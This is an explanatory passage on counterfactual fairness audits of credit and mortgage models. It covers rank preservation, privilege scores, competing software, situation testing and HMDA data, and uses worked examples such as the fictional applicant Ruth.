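The auditor repeats these steps for every other mediator and then for repayment itself, using the new savings values wherever repayment depends on savings. Men's records stay as they are. Finally, the auditor trains a new model, without gender, on the warped data. A new applicant's features go through the same steps before the model scores her, but her repayment doesn't, because it isn't known yet.

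Under the definition, Ruth's rank in step 3 should be her rank among women of her own age. But a dataset may include only a few 40-year-old women, so the procedure instead removes the average effect of age and ranks her among women of all ages. If savings vary more among older women than among younger ones, older women's ranks will be too extreme and younger women's too close to the middle.

Rank preservation would allow the equal-savings world above, but it limits the equal-pay world, where Q's income rises from 38 to 46 and passes P's, which rises from 42 to 44. Two women of the same age could not swap places like that. The swap is possible if Q is older and the pay gap grows with age, because the procedure then compares the two women with different men.

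### Same ranks, different order

Keeping every woman's rank in every feature does not keep her rank in the final score. R and S are two women of the same age, and their lender adds income to savings, both in thousands of dollars:

| | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| Income (rank among women) | 40 (50th percentile) | 44 (75th percentile) |
| Savings (rank among women) | 12 (75th percentile) | 6 (50th percentile) |
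| Real score | 52 | 50 |
| Income of a man with the same rank | 45 | 55 |
| Savings of a man with the same rank | 14 | 8 |
| Fair-world score | 59 | 63 |

R was ahead of S and is now behind her, although neither woman's rank in income or savings has changed. Moving from the 50th to the 75th percentile of income adds 4 points among women and 10 among men, while the same move in savings adds 6 points in both groups. S ranks higher in income, so she gains more from the change.

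Retraining the model can change the order of people even when everyone's features change by the same amount. In the toy equations from the first section, the real-world model is $36 + 0.3 \times \text{age} + 2 \times \text{savings}$ and the fair-world model is $42 + 0.5 \times \text{age} + \text{savings}$. In the real world, Ruth scores 60 and a 45-year-old woman with 5,000 dollars in savings scores 59.5. Both women have 4,000 dollars more in the fair world, and under the old model Ruth would still score higher, by 68 to 67.5. The new model gives less weight to savings and more to age, so the older woman scores higher, by 73.5 to 72.

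In the German credit data, Bothmann and colleagues found that every woman's prediction rose in the warped data but the women's order changed. They take the change in order as a sign that discrimination had affected some women more than others. That may be right, but R and S show that the spread of men's incomes can also change the order.

### Choices that reorder the list

The auditors of P and Q disagree about the causal graph. One draws an arrow from gender to savings and the other draws it from gender to income. Predictive accuracy may not settle such a dispute. Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, gave two simulated loan officers graphs that differed by a single arrow, from gender to credit risk, and they ranked German credit applicants with almost equal accuracy but reached different decisions on 65 of 300. (Neither did much better than guessing, which left them plenty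 of room to disagree.)

A wrong graph does not always change the order of affected people much, though. Bothmann and colleagues simulated loan data in which gender also affected applicants' age, then left that arrow out of the graph they used for the correction. Women's and men's average predictions stayed 3.6 percentage points apart, whereas in a simulation without that arrow, a correct graph had almost closed the gap. The estimated ranks of individuals still had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, so the missing arrow mostly distorted the size of people's gaps.

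Auditors who agree on every arrow may still disagree about which ones are unfair. *Privilege Scores* contains a method for splitting one person's gap by route. The method removes the arrows from gender to the mediators one at a time and records how much the old model's prediction changes at each step. Each change can depend on which arrows are already gone, so the method averages over every possible order of removal, using Shapley values. For Amina, the fictional mortgage applicant with a gap of 0.67, Bothmann and colleagues attribute 0.25 to her degree subject and 0.12 to her not having a leadership job. The other 0.30 comes from replacing the old model with one trained on warped data.

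If a court accepted the bank's argument that Amina's career path is a valid reason to expect a higher risk, her remaining gap would be 0.30. Another woman might have a gap of 0.50, none of it due to her career. This other woman would rank below Amina if every route counted, but above her if the court accepted the bank's argument.

One feature can also carry both a permitted and a forbidden effect. Gender may lower a woman's savings directly, and it may lower them indirectly by lowering her pay. Silva explains how a model can allow the effect through pay and block the direct one. The auditor keeps the woman's actual income and replaces her savings with what she would have saved on that income as a man. He adds that such versions are simple to state but that he would never call them easy to implement.

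The reference group matters for a similar reason to the spread of men's incomes. With men's circumstances as the standard, S scores 63 and R scores 59. With women's as the standard, both women keep their real incomes and savings, and the same formula gives R 52 and S 50. However, when Bothmann and colleagues reversed the direction in their simulation, individuals' ranks under the two standards had a correlation of 0.96. They recommend moving the smaller group towards the larger one, because the larger group's distributions are easier to estimate. This choice also affects the list, because if the standard is the women's own circumstances, the women's features do not change and the audit chiefly measures which men gained most from being men.

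The list of most affected people can also depend on the software. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker compared their residual procedure with fairadapt, a program by Plečko and Meinshausen, on the German credit data, using the same graph for both. Both methods preserve ranks, but fairadapt uses a large collection of decision trees to estimate a feature's whole distribution, while the residual procedure models only its average. Each analysis listed the four most affected women, and no woman appears on both lists.

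Some of that disagreement is probably noise. In the mortgage simulations in Bothmann and colleagues' *Privilege Scores*, each with 1,000 applicants, both programs estimated the average gap almost without bias, but the typical error for one person was about 11 percentage points of repayment probability. Leaving an arrow out of the graph raised that error to about 13 points for the residual procedure and 15 for fairadapt. Two applicants with estimated gaps of 20 and 25 points could therefore easily belong in the opposite order. An auditor can measure this uncertainty by resampling the applicants at random many times, repeating the analysis each time, and seeing how much each person's gap changes. Amina's 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 0.90, so she could change places with anyone whose gap lies in that range.

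### The link between a person's two worlds

More data would reduce the noise, and people can at least argue about the graph with evidence. Rank preservation is different, because it concerns two values of which each person only ever shows one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation*, state the assumption for causes in general, such as taking a medicine. Applied to savings, let $Y_w$ be a person's savings as a woman, $Y_m$ their savings as a man, and $Z$ the features that gender does not affect, such as age. The assumption is that of any two people with the same $Z$, whoever would have more savings as a woman would also have more as a man. For a person with the values $y_w$ and $y_m$, it follows that

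$$P(Y_w \le y_w \mid Z) = P(Y_m \le y_m \mid Z).$$

If no hidden factor distorts the comparison of men and women with the same $Z$, an auditor can get the left side of the equation from women's records and the distribution on the right from men's records, then solve for $y_m$, the only unknown. The assumption that people keep the same order in both worlds is slightly weaker than the toy equations, because it allows Ruth's personal term $U$ to differ between the worlds.

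Yes-or-no features give many people the same rank. Suppose 60% of women but only 40% of men have small savings. A third of the women with small savings must then move to adequate savings in the fair world, but they are tied in rank, so rank cannot determine which ones move. The residual procedure breaks the tie with each woman's predicted probability of having small savings. In the German credit graph, that prediction depends only on age and gender, so two women with the same savings entry can have different entries in the fair world because of their ages.

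The assumption also decides who has the largest gap. Nora is 40, like Ruth, but has 10,000 dollars, which puts her as far above the women's average as Ruth is below it. The table gives the savings that each woman would have on average as a man:

| Assumption | Ruth (6,000) | Nora (10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks carry over, and men's savings vary as much as women's | 10,000 (+4,000) | 14,000 (+4,000) |
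| Ranks carry over, and men's savings vary twice as much | 8,000 (+2,000) | 16,000 (+6,000) |
| Correlation of 0.5 between the two worlds, equal variation | 11,000 (+5,000) | 13,000 (+3,000) |

An auditor can use men's records to find out whether the variation in men's savings is equal or double. But no records show whether ranks carry over fully or only in part, because that depends on the cross-world correlation, which even an ideal experiment could not reveal. If ranks carry over only in part, women near the bottom have lost more on average than women near the top. An auditor who assumes full rank preservation would report that Ruth and Nora lost the same amount. Bothmann and colleagues call their approach "quasi-individual" because they accept that individual effects can never be identified.

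Ranks also depend on who applied. Silva discusses an example from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic about law school applicants with a severe disability. Anyone who earns good enough grades to apply despite the disability is probably exceptional, but so are the other disabled applicants. Such a person looks average among them, so her counterfactual self is an average applicant without the disability. Ruth's rank would be lowered in the same way if only unusually well-off women applied to her lender.

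Silva replies that the causal model can include the assumption that the disability never raises anyone's grades. Then, of two applicants with equal grades, the disabled one would have done at least as well as the other if neither had been disabled. A predictor that rewards grades in both worlds will score the disabled applicant at least as high. This recovers some of the lost information, but it requires another assumption about people's unseen values.

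### Whether a fair score should keep people in order

Rosenblatt and Witter think a fair algorithm should not reorder people within a group. They say an algorithm preserves group ordering if its predictions rank the members of each protected group in the same order as the original, possibly unfair labels. They argue that someone who does better than another person under the same unfair conditions should also do better once those conditions are gone. They also expect a stable order to make fair algorithms easier to understand and trust.

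Rosenblatt and Witter's proposal grew out of their experiment on law students. They drew 40 Black men at random from the records and ranked them by predicted first-year grades under six methods. One was an ordinary regression that included race and sex. Two simple corrections kept the regression's order, because they only convert a student's standing within his group into the same standing in the whole population. The other three methods, which came from the 2017 paper on counterfactual fairness, changed the order substantially, and their orders also differed from one another. All six methods had similar errors (between 0.88 and 0.94), so accuracy was little help in choosing between the orders.

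Silva says the change in order is to be expected, because the methods use different information and the law school data are so noisy that small changes in a model change many people's ranks. He also ranked students by the regression and by their actual grades, without using counterfactual methods, and found that the two orders were only weakly related. Keeping the regression's order would therefore preserve a ranking that was already a poor guide to students' grades.

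Silva also objects that one of the three shuffling methods has nothing to do with counterfactual fairness, since it only drops race and sex from the regression. The method is still useful because the 40 men share the same race and sex, so dropping those inputs can change their order only by changing the weights on their test scores and college grades. The weight on Ruth's savings changed for a similar reason. Some of the instability in the experiment therefore comes from changes in ordinary regression weights.

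Rosenblatt and Witter also give a proof, their Proposition 9, that counterfactual fairness can conflict with a stable order. It involves two people, Teal and Lucas. The protected attribute is height, and the background factor is charm, which the data do not reveal. A coin flip makes exactly one of the two charming. The predictor forecasts success for charming people if they are short, and for charmless people if they are tall:

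| | Teal is charming | Lucas is charming |
|---|---|---|
| Both short | Teal ahead | Lucas ahead |
| Both tall | Lucas ahead | Teal ahead |

Each man has a 50% chance of a favourable prediction whether he is short or tall, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. But whichever way the coin falls, changing the men's heights reverses their order.

Silva objects that the proof makes Lucas's charm depend on Teal's, and that counterfactual fairness does not account for dependence between people. The proof as written does have this dependence, but the reversal doesn't need it. With a separate coin for each man, exactly one of them would be charming half the time, and the reversal would still occur in those cases. The example works because the definition compares probabilities. Once Teal's charm is known, his height completely determines his prediction. A stricter definition, requiring the same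 prediction for the same background factors, would reject this predictor. Silva mentions that the 2017 paper considered stricter definitions, but he thinks they differ from the published one only in "essentially useless scenarios".

A better argument for keeping the order comes from work on demographic parity. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, derived the most accurate predictor that satisfies parity when the model may use the protected attribute. For a member of group $s$, which makes up a share $p_s$ of a population with two groups, it is

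$$g^*(x, s) = p_s\, f^*(x, s) + (1 - p_s)\, t^*(x, s).$$

Here $f^*$ is the best prediction without any fairness condition, and $t^*$ is the prediction for a person with the same rank in the other group. Suppose the groups are equally large, and the 30th percentile of the scores is 60 among women and 70 among men. The woman and the man at that percentile both get 65. Everybody keeps their place within their own group, so in this setting preserving the order doesn't reduce accuracy any more than parity already does.

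The result changes if the model may not use the attribute, as is the case for American lenders. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that the most accurate predictor satisfying demographic parity then generally fails to preserve order. Its output depends on both how likely the applicant is to repay and how strongly the application suggests one group or the other. Two women who are equally likely to repay can get different scores because one's application looks more like a man's. This difference is hard to defend as a correction for past discrimination, and a rule that preserved the order would prevent it.

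The same rule can do harm when discrimination has affected the members of a group unequally. If gender affected only savings, P trails Q by 6 points because of a disadvantage that lowered P's score by 10 points and left Q's unchanged. Any method that preserves their order keeps P below Q. If the lender closes the average gap by giving each woman 5 points, P has 47 and Q has 53, so with a cutoff of 50 the lender approves Q and refuses P. In the equal-savings world, it would approve P and refuse Q. The remedy therefore removes the group's average loss but gives the loan to the wrong woman. If gender affected only pay, the same remedy would produce the right decisions. Preserving the order is harmless only if no two members' gaps differ by more than the distance between their real scores, and a lender cannot check this without estimating the gaps.

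Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, reject the real-world order as a standard. They require equal treatment for applicants who would be equal in the fair world, whereas the original form of individual fairness is based on how similar applicants are in the real world. Two women with the same score today may therefore deserve different scores if discrimination harmed one of them more.

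The rank-preserving procedure can change people's order when their unequal losses come from different features, as they did for P and Q, but not when the losses occur within one feature. Suppose two women of the same age would both earn 50,000 dollars as men. The first has a fair-minded employer and earns 48,000, while the second has a prejudiced employer and earns 36,000. The procedure ranks the first high among women and the second low, then gives them the incomes of men with the same ranks, say 60,000 and 40,000. The first woman therefore appears to have lost 12,000 dollars instead of 2,000, and the second appears to have lost 4,000 instead of 14,000.

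## Tests on simulated applicants and public credit data

In a simulation, researchers can check whether an estimated fair-world score is right, because they write the equations for both the real and the fair world. They can't check this with real records. Bothmann and colleagues tried their rank-preserving procedure first on simulated applicants and then on a public set of German loan records.

### A fair world made on a computer

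Each simulated applicant has a gender, an age, a loan amount, savings (small or adequate), and a credit risk (good or bad). Gender affects the last three. To create the fair world, Bothmann and colleagues reran the equations with every applicant set to male, so that gender could make no difference. They repeated this 1,000 times, each time using 10,000 applicants to fit the models and another 1,000 to test them.

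Before the correction, women's predicted chance of being a good risk averaged 11.2 percentage points below men's. Afterwards, it averaged 0.2 points above. To test whether the procedure also identified which women had the largest gaps, Bothmann and colleagues ranked the women by estimated gap and by true gap. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.893, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For fairadapt, the rival program that uses decision trees, it was 0.811.

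The simulation gave the residual procedure an advantage, though, because the procedure's models had the same mathematical form as the equations that produced the data, while fairadapt had to learn the form from examples. With real applicants, nobody knows the right form, so fairadapt might do better.

The simulated fair world may also obey rank preservation by design. Bothmann and colleagues started the random number generator from the same seed in both worlds, to make the worlds comparable, so the program produced the same sequence of random numbers twice. If each woman gets the same numbers both times, bad luck that leaves her near the bottom among women in the real world also leaves her near the bottom in the fair one, which is exactly what the procedure assumes. (The same seed doesn't guarantee this. Programs that draw from a gamma distribution, as this simulation does for ages and loan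 amounts, sometimes discard a number and draw another, so the two sequences can slip out of step.)

If they had given every woman fresh random numbers in the fair world, women as a group would have had the same range of savings and loan amounts, so the group results would still have held. But a woman's rank in one world would have predicted her rank in the other only through her age, and the procedure would have identified many of the wrong women. To the extent that the random numbers did match across the two worlds, the 0.893 measures how well the procedure recovers a fair world where people keep their ranks, and it is not evidence that Ruth would keep hers.

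When Bothmann and colleagues left out the arrow from gender to age, the correlation rose to 0.95 even though the estimates got worse. In most runs the residual procedure understated women's gaps by an average of about 2.6 points, and fairadapt understated them by about 5.5 points.

They attribute the higher correlation to stronger discrimination in that simulation, and a little algebra shows how this can happen. If a woman's estimated gap is her true gap plus a random error, the correlation between estimated and true gaps is

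$$r = \frac{\sigma_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}},$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of the true gaps and $\sigma_e$ that of the errors. To take invented figures, true gaps that vary by 4 points and errors that vary by 2 give a correlation of 0.89. If the true gaps vary by 6 points and the errors still by 2, the correlation is 0.95. The estimates are no more accurate in the second case, but the women are further apart, so the errors change fewer of their places. An error that is the same for everybody does not enter the formula at all. An auditor could understate every gap by 3 points and still get the order exactly right.

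A 3-point error would change the auditor's conclusion about Ruth. Her fair-world score is 72, above the cutoff of 70, but the auditor would estimate it at 69 and conclude that the lender would have refused her anyway.

The missing arrow did not show up in approval rates. With the wrong graph, the corrected model classed women and men as good risks at the same rate, so the adverse impact ratio averaged 1.00, up from 0.82 before the correction. Women's average score was still lower, but the ratio depends only on the share of each group above the cutoff. The problem was visible in the error rates, because the share of bad risks that the model accepted was 29% lower among women than among men.

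### Two lists of women from the German credit data

The German credit data contain 1,000 loan records. Bothmann and colleagues trained their models on 800 and tested them on the other 200. The ordinary model classified 71% of the men and 71% of the women correctly. With the residual procedure, the figures were 70% for men and 75% for women, and with fairadapt they were 72% and 69%. These differences mean little because, if about 60 of the 200 were women, four percentage points is two or three people. For women, the corrected models also predict altered outcomes instead of the real ones.

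Both corrections did well on group metrics. Bothmann and colleagues ran five checks, which compare such things as approval rates and error rates between women and men. The ordinary model passed one. Leaving gender out raised that to three, fairadapt passed four, and the residual procedure passed all five. But the two corrections disagreed about individuals, as their lists of the four most affected women show:

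| Procedure | Age | Loan amount | Real score | Fair-world score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 22 | 1,567 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Residual | 20 | 1,282 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Residual | 22 | 1,808 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Residual | 21 | 1,049 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| fairadapt | 24 | 4,308 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| fairadapt | 37 | 7,685 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| fairadapt | 26 | 1,453 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
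| fairadapt | 27 | 343 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

Small savings were the main reason under both procedures. All eight women had small savings in the real records and adequate savings in the altered ones, and both procedures changed savings far more than loan amounts. But many women had small savings, and the procedures differ on which of them lost the most.

The residual procedure may favour the youngest women partly because it uses age to break ties in savings. If small savings are more common among the young, as seems likely, the procedure moves the youngest women to adequate savings first. Its top four are also almost tied, so a slight change in the estimates could replace them all. Bothmann and colleagues consider the two sets of results comparable in that young women lost most. That fits the broad pattern, although fairadapt ranks a woman of 37 second.

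A lender could use either list to decide which kinds of application to review by hand. But if it paid compensation to the top four, who got the money would depend on the choice of software. Neither list shows that a bank discriminated against these women, because the causal graph behind both is only an illustration.

Some men's scores also changed, because the retrained model weighs their unaltered records differently. Some older men got lower scores, including a 74-year-old whose score fell from 0.80 to 0.71 under fairadapt. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers age as well as sex, so an American lender that adopted such a model to address sex discrimination might create a legal problem over age.

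### Finding a real person to compare

Warped records are estimates that can differ between programs. Other methods use real men to represent the man Ruth would have been, but they select different men.

In the form of situation testing that computer scientists introduced in 2011, the auditor finds a set number of women and men, here 15 of each, whose ages and savings are closest to Ruth's, and flags her case if the lender refused a larger share of the women. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, use the same women but compare them with the 15 men closest to Ruth's full counterfactual, a 40-year-old man with 10,000 dollars.

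They tried both versions on 5,000 artificial applicants to a bank that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000. In these data, being a woman lowers a person's salary by $15,000 on average and lowers her balance too. The table shows how many of the 1,712 women each method flagged. The last row counts the women whom the bank refused but would have approved as men. This count doesn't depend on any neighbours.

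| Size of each comparison group | 15 | 50 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation testing | 55 | 84 | 204 |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 | 342 | 534 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 376 | 376 | 376 |

With groups of 15, counterfactual situation testing flagged all 55 women that ordinary situation testing flagged, and 233 more. For those 233, the bank had refused 92% of the similar women and 99% of the similar men, so the ordinary test did not flag them. But the bank had refused only 5% of the men who resembled the women's counterfactuals.

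Even the 55 cases are doubtful. The bank's rule ignores gender, so an attribute flip would not change any decision. Situation testing flagged these women because the closest men did not have exactly the same salary and balance. Under the bank's formula, the women in these comparisons averaged about $224,800, just below the cutoff, and the men about $227,900, just above it. Yet 44 of the 55 cases were statistically significant.

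The counterfactual version also flags some women who got the loan. When Alvarez and Ruggieri added each woman and her male counterfactual to the two groups of 15, the number of flagged women rose from 288 to 420. The 420 include all 376 in the table's last row and 44 women whom the bank would have treated the same as men. Alvarez and Ruggieri take such cases as evidence that a counterfactually fair model can still discriminate near the cutoff. But for each of these 44, the bank approved every man in the comparison group, including her own counterfactual, so she was approved too. The method flagged her because the bank had refused some other women just below the cutoff.

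The result also depends on the size of the groups. Larger groups include less similar people, and once they include everybody, each woman's result is the difference between women's and men's refusal rates, so the individual test becomes a test of demographic parity. Alvarez and Ruggieri expect the size to be determined by a court or by the precision the case requires.

They also attach a margin of error to each comparison, which counterfactual fairness lacks. If $p_c$ is the refusal rate among the $k$ women and $p_t$ the rate among the $k$ men, the margin is proportional to

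$$\sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_c) + p_t(1-p_t)}{k}}.$$

For one woman, the bank refused all 16 people in the women's group and none of the 16 in the men's, so the formula gives a margin of error of zero. That is too small for groups of this size, and the formula also leaves out uncertainty about the causal graph.

The same method can reveal harm that separate tests for race and gender miss. Alvarez and Ruggieri applied an invented admission rule to real records of 21,790 law school applicants. They found 8 non-white women who failed both a test for race and a separate test for gender. When they treated being a non-white woman as a single attribute, they found 130. Most of the additional women had failed the race test but not the gender test, because the rule rejected nearly everyone in both groups that the gender test compared.

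Counterfactual situation testing requires the full causal graph and its equations, and Alvarez and Ruggieri assume that no hidden factor influences several variables at once. They knew the equations for the artificial bank because they had written them. In a real dispute, they would have the parties agree on a graph, and they consider its truth secondary. A lender and a refused applicant may struggle to agree, since the choice of graph largely determines who wins.

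*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) matches all the women to all the men at once, without a causal graph. It uses each man once and makes the total distance between partners as small as possible. This method, called optimal transport, can pair people who are not each other's nearest neighbours. Suppose three women have savings of 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 dollars and three men have 8,000, 10,000 and 15,000. If distances are squared, as in FlipTest, and savings are counted in thousands, pairing them in order gives a total of $16 + 16 + 49 = 81$. If the woman and the man who both have 8,000 are paired, the other women get more distant partners and the total is at least 117. The method therefore compares the woman who has 8,000 with the man who has 15,000.

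This method gives the same result as rank preservation when savings is the only feature, but with more features it treats every difference between the groups as an effect of gender. If the women who apply are younger than the men, the men they are paired with will tend to be older, and the method wrongly counts that age difference as an effect of gender.

FlipTest then counts the refused women with approved partners and the approved women with refused partners. The approval rates determine only the difference between these two numbers, so both can be large even when the lender satisfies demographic parity. Black and colleagues compare two such sets of women in artificial hiring data that contain only hair length and work experience. Women who were hired when their partners weren't tended to have much longer hair than women in the opposite position, so the model may have disadvantaged women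 with short hair. Black and colleagues warn that a woman whose decision differs from her partner's isn't necessarily a victim of discrimination, because the employer or lender may have a good reason for the difference, and they recommend further investigation.

In *Peer-induced Fairness*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2024) study access to finance among small and medium-sized businesses in the UK. Their protected attribute is being a micro-firm, the smallest class of business. For each micro-firm, they look for larger firms with a similar statistical profile and use these peers' outcomes in place of the unknown counterfactual. They report that 41.51% of micro-firms faced discrimination. An outside auditor can use this method without access to the lender's model.

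Fang and colleagues say their method can tell discrimination from a firm's own limitations, but it assumes the two groups are comparable. A very small firm may be a riskier borrower because it is small, for example if it depends on one customer. A bank that treats such a firm differently from larger firms would then be responding to risk. Firm size is also unlike race or sex, so the 41.51% is weak evidence of how often lenders discriminate against people.

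*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* uses a nearest-neighbour method to test for a different kind of unfairness, in which a model bases its predictions for similar people on different reasons. The method pairs each applicant with the person in the other group who has the most similar financial features, such as income and credit score, and the same recorded outcome. It then compares the reasons for the model's two predictions. For example, a model might approve a man mainly for his credit score and a similar woman mainly for her work history, a difference that would not show in their outcomes.

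The method measures the reasons for an applicant's score by dividing the difference between that score and a baseline applicant's score among the features. The choice of baseline can falsely suggest discrimination. Suppose a woman earns 60,000 dollars and the man paired with her earns 62,000, while the average is 50,000 for women and 55,000 for men. If each is compared with their own group's average, her income is 10,000 dollars above the baseline and his is 7,000 above, so the model seems to give hers more weight. If both are compared with the women's average, the figures are 10,000 and 12,000, and the remaining difference comes from his slightly higher pay.

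Models that had passed outcome-based fairness tests still often used different reasons for the two groups, on datasets including artificial data, the German credit data and US mortgage records. Adding a penalty for such differences during training reduced them substantially, with a modest loss in performance. But the method would find nothing wrong at Ruth's lender, because it would pair her with a man who has about 6,000 dollars, and the lender's formula gives savings the same weight for everybody. The method treats income and savings as merit, so it ignores any effect gender had on them. Requiring the same recorded outcome can also hide discrimination. If the outcome is the lender's own past decision, the method pairs a woman refused because of her gender with a man refused for some other reason.

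*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* does not claim that its pairs are true counterfactuals. The same caution applies to any method that uses a real man's record as Ruth's counterfactual, because Ruth would not have had his history if she had been a man.

### Loan terms that the bank chose

Credit datasets often include the loan's amount, length or interest rate, which the bank may have set, but all these comparisons treat them as describing the applicant. In *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, Majumdar, Kanubala and colleagues separate these terms from the applicant's own features and ask what terms a woman would have got if she were a man. Their method covers approved applicants, so it can find unfairness that approval rates don't show.

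They measure two differences. Write $z$ for the terms a woman received, $x$ for her own features and $x_{\text{man}}$ for the features she would have had as a man. If $z(\text{man}, x)$ stands for the terms that the bank would offer a man with features $x$, the total and direct disparities for a numerical term such as the interest rate are

$$\text{total} = \mathbb{E}\big[z(\text{man}, x_{\text{man}}) - z\big], \qquad \text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\big[z(\text{man}, x) - z\big].$$

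Suppose another bank lends to Ruth. It charges 14% interest, minus 0.2 points for every thousand dollars of savings, plus 1 point for women. Ruth pays 13.8%. A man with the same savings, 6,000 dollars, would pay 12.8%, so the direct disparity is −1 point. If Ruth were a man, she would have had 10,000 dollars in savings and paid 12%, so the total disparity is −1.8 points. The remaining 0.8 points come from the effect of gender on her savings.

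Majumdar and colleagues then estimate how often the different terms would have changed whether a woman repaid or defaulted. They keep her own features the same and give her the terms she would have got as a man. If Ruth defaulted at 13.8% but would have repaid at 12%, the bank's pricing caused her default. A model trained on her record would learn that applicants like Ruth are bad risks. Majumdar and colleagues therefore replace the unfair terms in old records, and the outcomes that followed from them, before training a new model.

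In four lending datasets, fair approval decisions did not correct unequal terms, and fairer terms led to better outcomes for both lenders and borrowers. These are estimates from a causal model, which assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the terms and repayment, and that similar applicants received a wide enough range of terms to compare.

The distinction would also affect the German credit analysis, where Bothmann and colleagues treat the loan amount as something the applicant asked for. If the bank had cut the amounts it offered to women, their smaller loans would be partly the bank's doing, and an auditor who matched women to men with equally small loans would miss the cut. A bank can also test part of this directly by offering better terms to a small random group of borrowers and seeing whether more of them repay, although it can't change an applicant's gender.

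## Evidence from real lending records

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) requires most American mortgage lenders to report each application they receive, including the applicant's race and sex, the loan requested and the outcome. This gives researchers millions of real decisions to study, compared with 1,000 loans in the German credit data. But the public records don't show applicants' credit scores or whether borrowers repaid their loans.

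### Privilege scores for mortgage applicants

Bothmann and colleagues calculated privilege scores for 2022 applications in Louisiana, Wisconsin and New York County (Manhattan). Privilege scores have the opposite sign to counterfactual gaps, so a negative score means the person was worse off in the real world. Because there are no repayment data, the models predict approval instead. The scores therefore estimate how race affected an applicant's chances of approval across all the lenders in an area, and don't test any one lender's algorithm.

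For each application, the models use the loan amount, whether its purpose was to buy a home, whether the applicant's debt payments were below 36% of income, the applicant's sex, and whether the applicant was over 62. Race is either white or non-white. The assumed graph has arrows from race to the amount, the purpose, the debt ratio and the decision.

| | Louisiana | Wisconsin | New York County |
|---|---|---|---|
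| Applications | 73,790 | 165,004 | 14,708 |
| White applicants approved | 70.7% | 83.7% | 83.2% |
| Non-white applicants approved | 46.7% | 73.4% | 79.5% |
| Difference in approval (points) | 24.0 | 10.3 | 3.7 |
| Average privilege score, non-white | −0.249 | −0.102 | −0.039 |
| Effect of race on the score | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The scores come from the fifth of each dataset that Bothmann and colleagues held back for testing (14,758 applications in Louisiana). For the last row, they regressed each score on race and the other entries. In Louisiana, a white applicant's score was 0.22 higher than that of a non-white applicant with otherwise identical entries. They conclude that racial bias was twice as high there as in Wisconsin and five times as high as in New York County.

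The average scores are almost the same as the raw differences in approval rates. This is expected, because the procedure moves non-white applicants onto the white applicants' distributions, including their distribution of approvals. So on average, the method adds little to a comparison of approval rates except the claim that race caused the difference, which comes from the graph.

The method also gives a separate figure for each person. In Louisiana, 5% of non-white applicants scored below −0.815 and 5% scored above 0.037. This range shows the spread between people, not a margin of error. Taken literally, it means race disadvantaged some applicants by more than 80 percentage points and others not at all, so the average of 25 points describes few of them.

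However, the spread depends heavily on the software. With fairadapt, the average was nearly the same (−0.243), but the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile narrowed to −0.451 to −0.058. The two programs' lists of the six lowest-scoring applicants also had no one in common.

The residual procedure's six applicants were non-white women aged 62 or under with identical entries. Each wanted 85,000 dollars to buy a home and had a debt ratio of 36% or more. Their predicted chance of approval was 18% in the real world and 100% in the fair one. The 100% figure is hard to believe, since Louisiana's lenders approved only 71% of white applicants. The procedure reached it by changing the women's loan purpose from 1 (buying a home) to 0.24, which no real application can have. That value also implies that most such women would have wanted a different kind of loan in the fair world. In New York County,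 the procedure assigned a fair-world loan of minus 84,770 dollars to a woman who had asked for 15,000 dollars.

Fairadapt avoids fractional loan purposes but produces other odd results. The six Louisiana applicants it identified as most *privileged* were all non-white women, each asking for $5,000 to buy a home. Their chance of approval fell from 70% in the real world to 46% in the fair world.

Changes in the application features (loan amount, debt ratio and purpose) account for only about 0.07 of the average loss of 0.249 in Louisiana. The other 0.18 comes from replacing the real-world model with one trained on warped data. Bothmann and colleagues suggest that race may have its effect mainly through features missing from the data, or that lenders may discriminate directly. A lender would be responsible for direct discrimination but perhaps not for the effect of missing features, and these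 records are not enough to distinguish the two.

### What the interval and the missing credit score leave open

The confidence interval for a person's score comes from repeating the analysis on resampled applications, so it shows how much the score depends on which applications are in the data. It does not cover errors in the graph or in rank preservation, because every repetition uses the same graph and assumes that people keep their ranks. Ten times as many applications would make the interval much narrower without making the graph more likely to be right. Bothmann and colleagues note that an algorithm could infer the graph again in each repetition, which would cover part of the uncertainty about the arrows. No similar step can cover the uncertainty about how a person's two worlds are linked.

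In the mortgage simulations, intervals designed to contain the true score 90% of the time did so about 97% of the time, and still about 95% of the time when an arrow was left out of the causal graph. With the arrow missing, however, the residual procedure's intervals for one component of the score, the general shift between the two worlds, contained the true value only 31% of the time. An applicant could therefore get a reliable interval for her total loss but a misleading account of its sources.

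Missing variables are a bigger problem for a claim about one applicant. Suppose two of the six Louisiana women had credit scores of 780 and 560. The model gives both an 18% chance of approval because that is roughly the average for people with the same recorded data. If the model also used credit scores, it might give them chances of 60% and 5%. The first woman's chance could then rise by at most 40 points, so she could not have lost 82. The privilege score of −0.82 describes a profile that both women share, and it may be wrong for each of them.

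If race has affected people's credit scores, that effect is included in the part of the privilege score that comes from retraining, where it looks the same as direct discrimination. The models also lack income, property value and the lender's name. If non-white applicants more often apply to lenders that refuse most people, they will have lower approval rates even if every lender treats applicants of all races alike.

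Bothmann and colleagues also leave the outcome unclear. They reduce HMDA's eight outcome codes to two, and call the favourable one "approved" in one place and "originated" in another. If it means "originated", an applicant who turned down the lender's offer counts as unsuccessful.

### Splitting the denial gap in New York State

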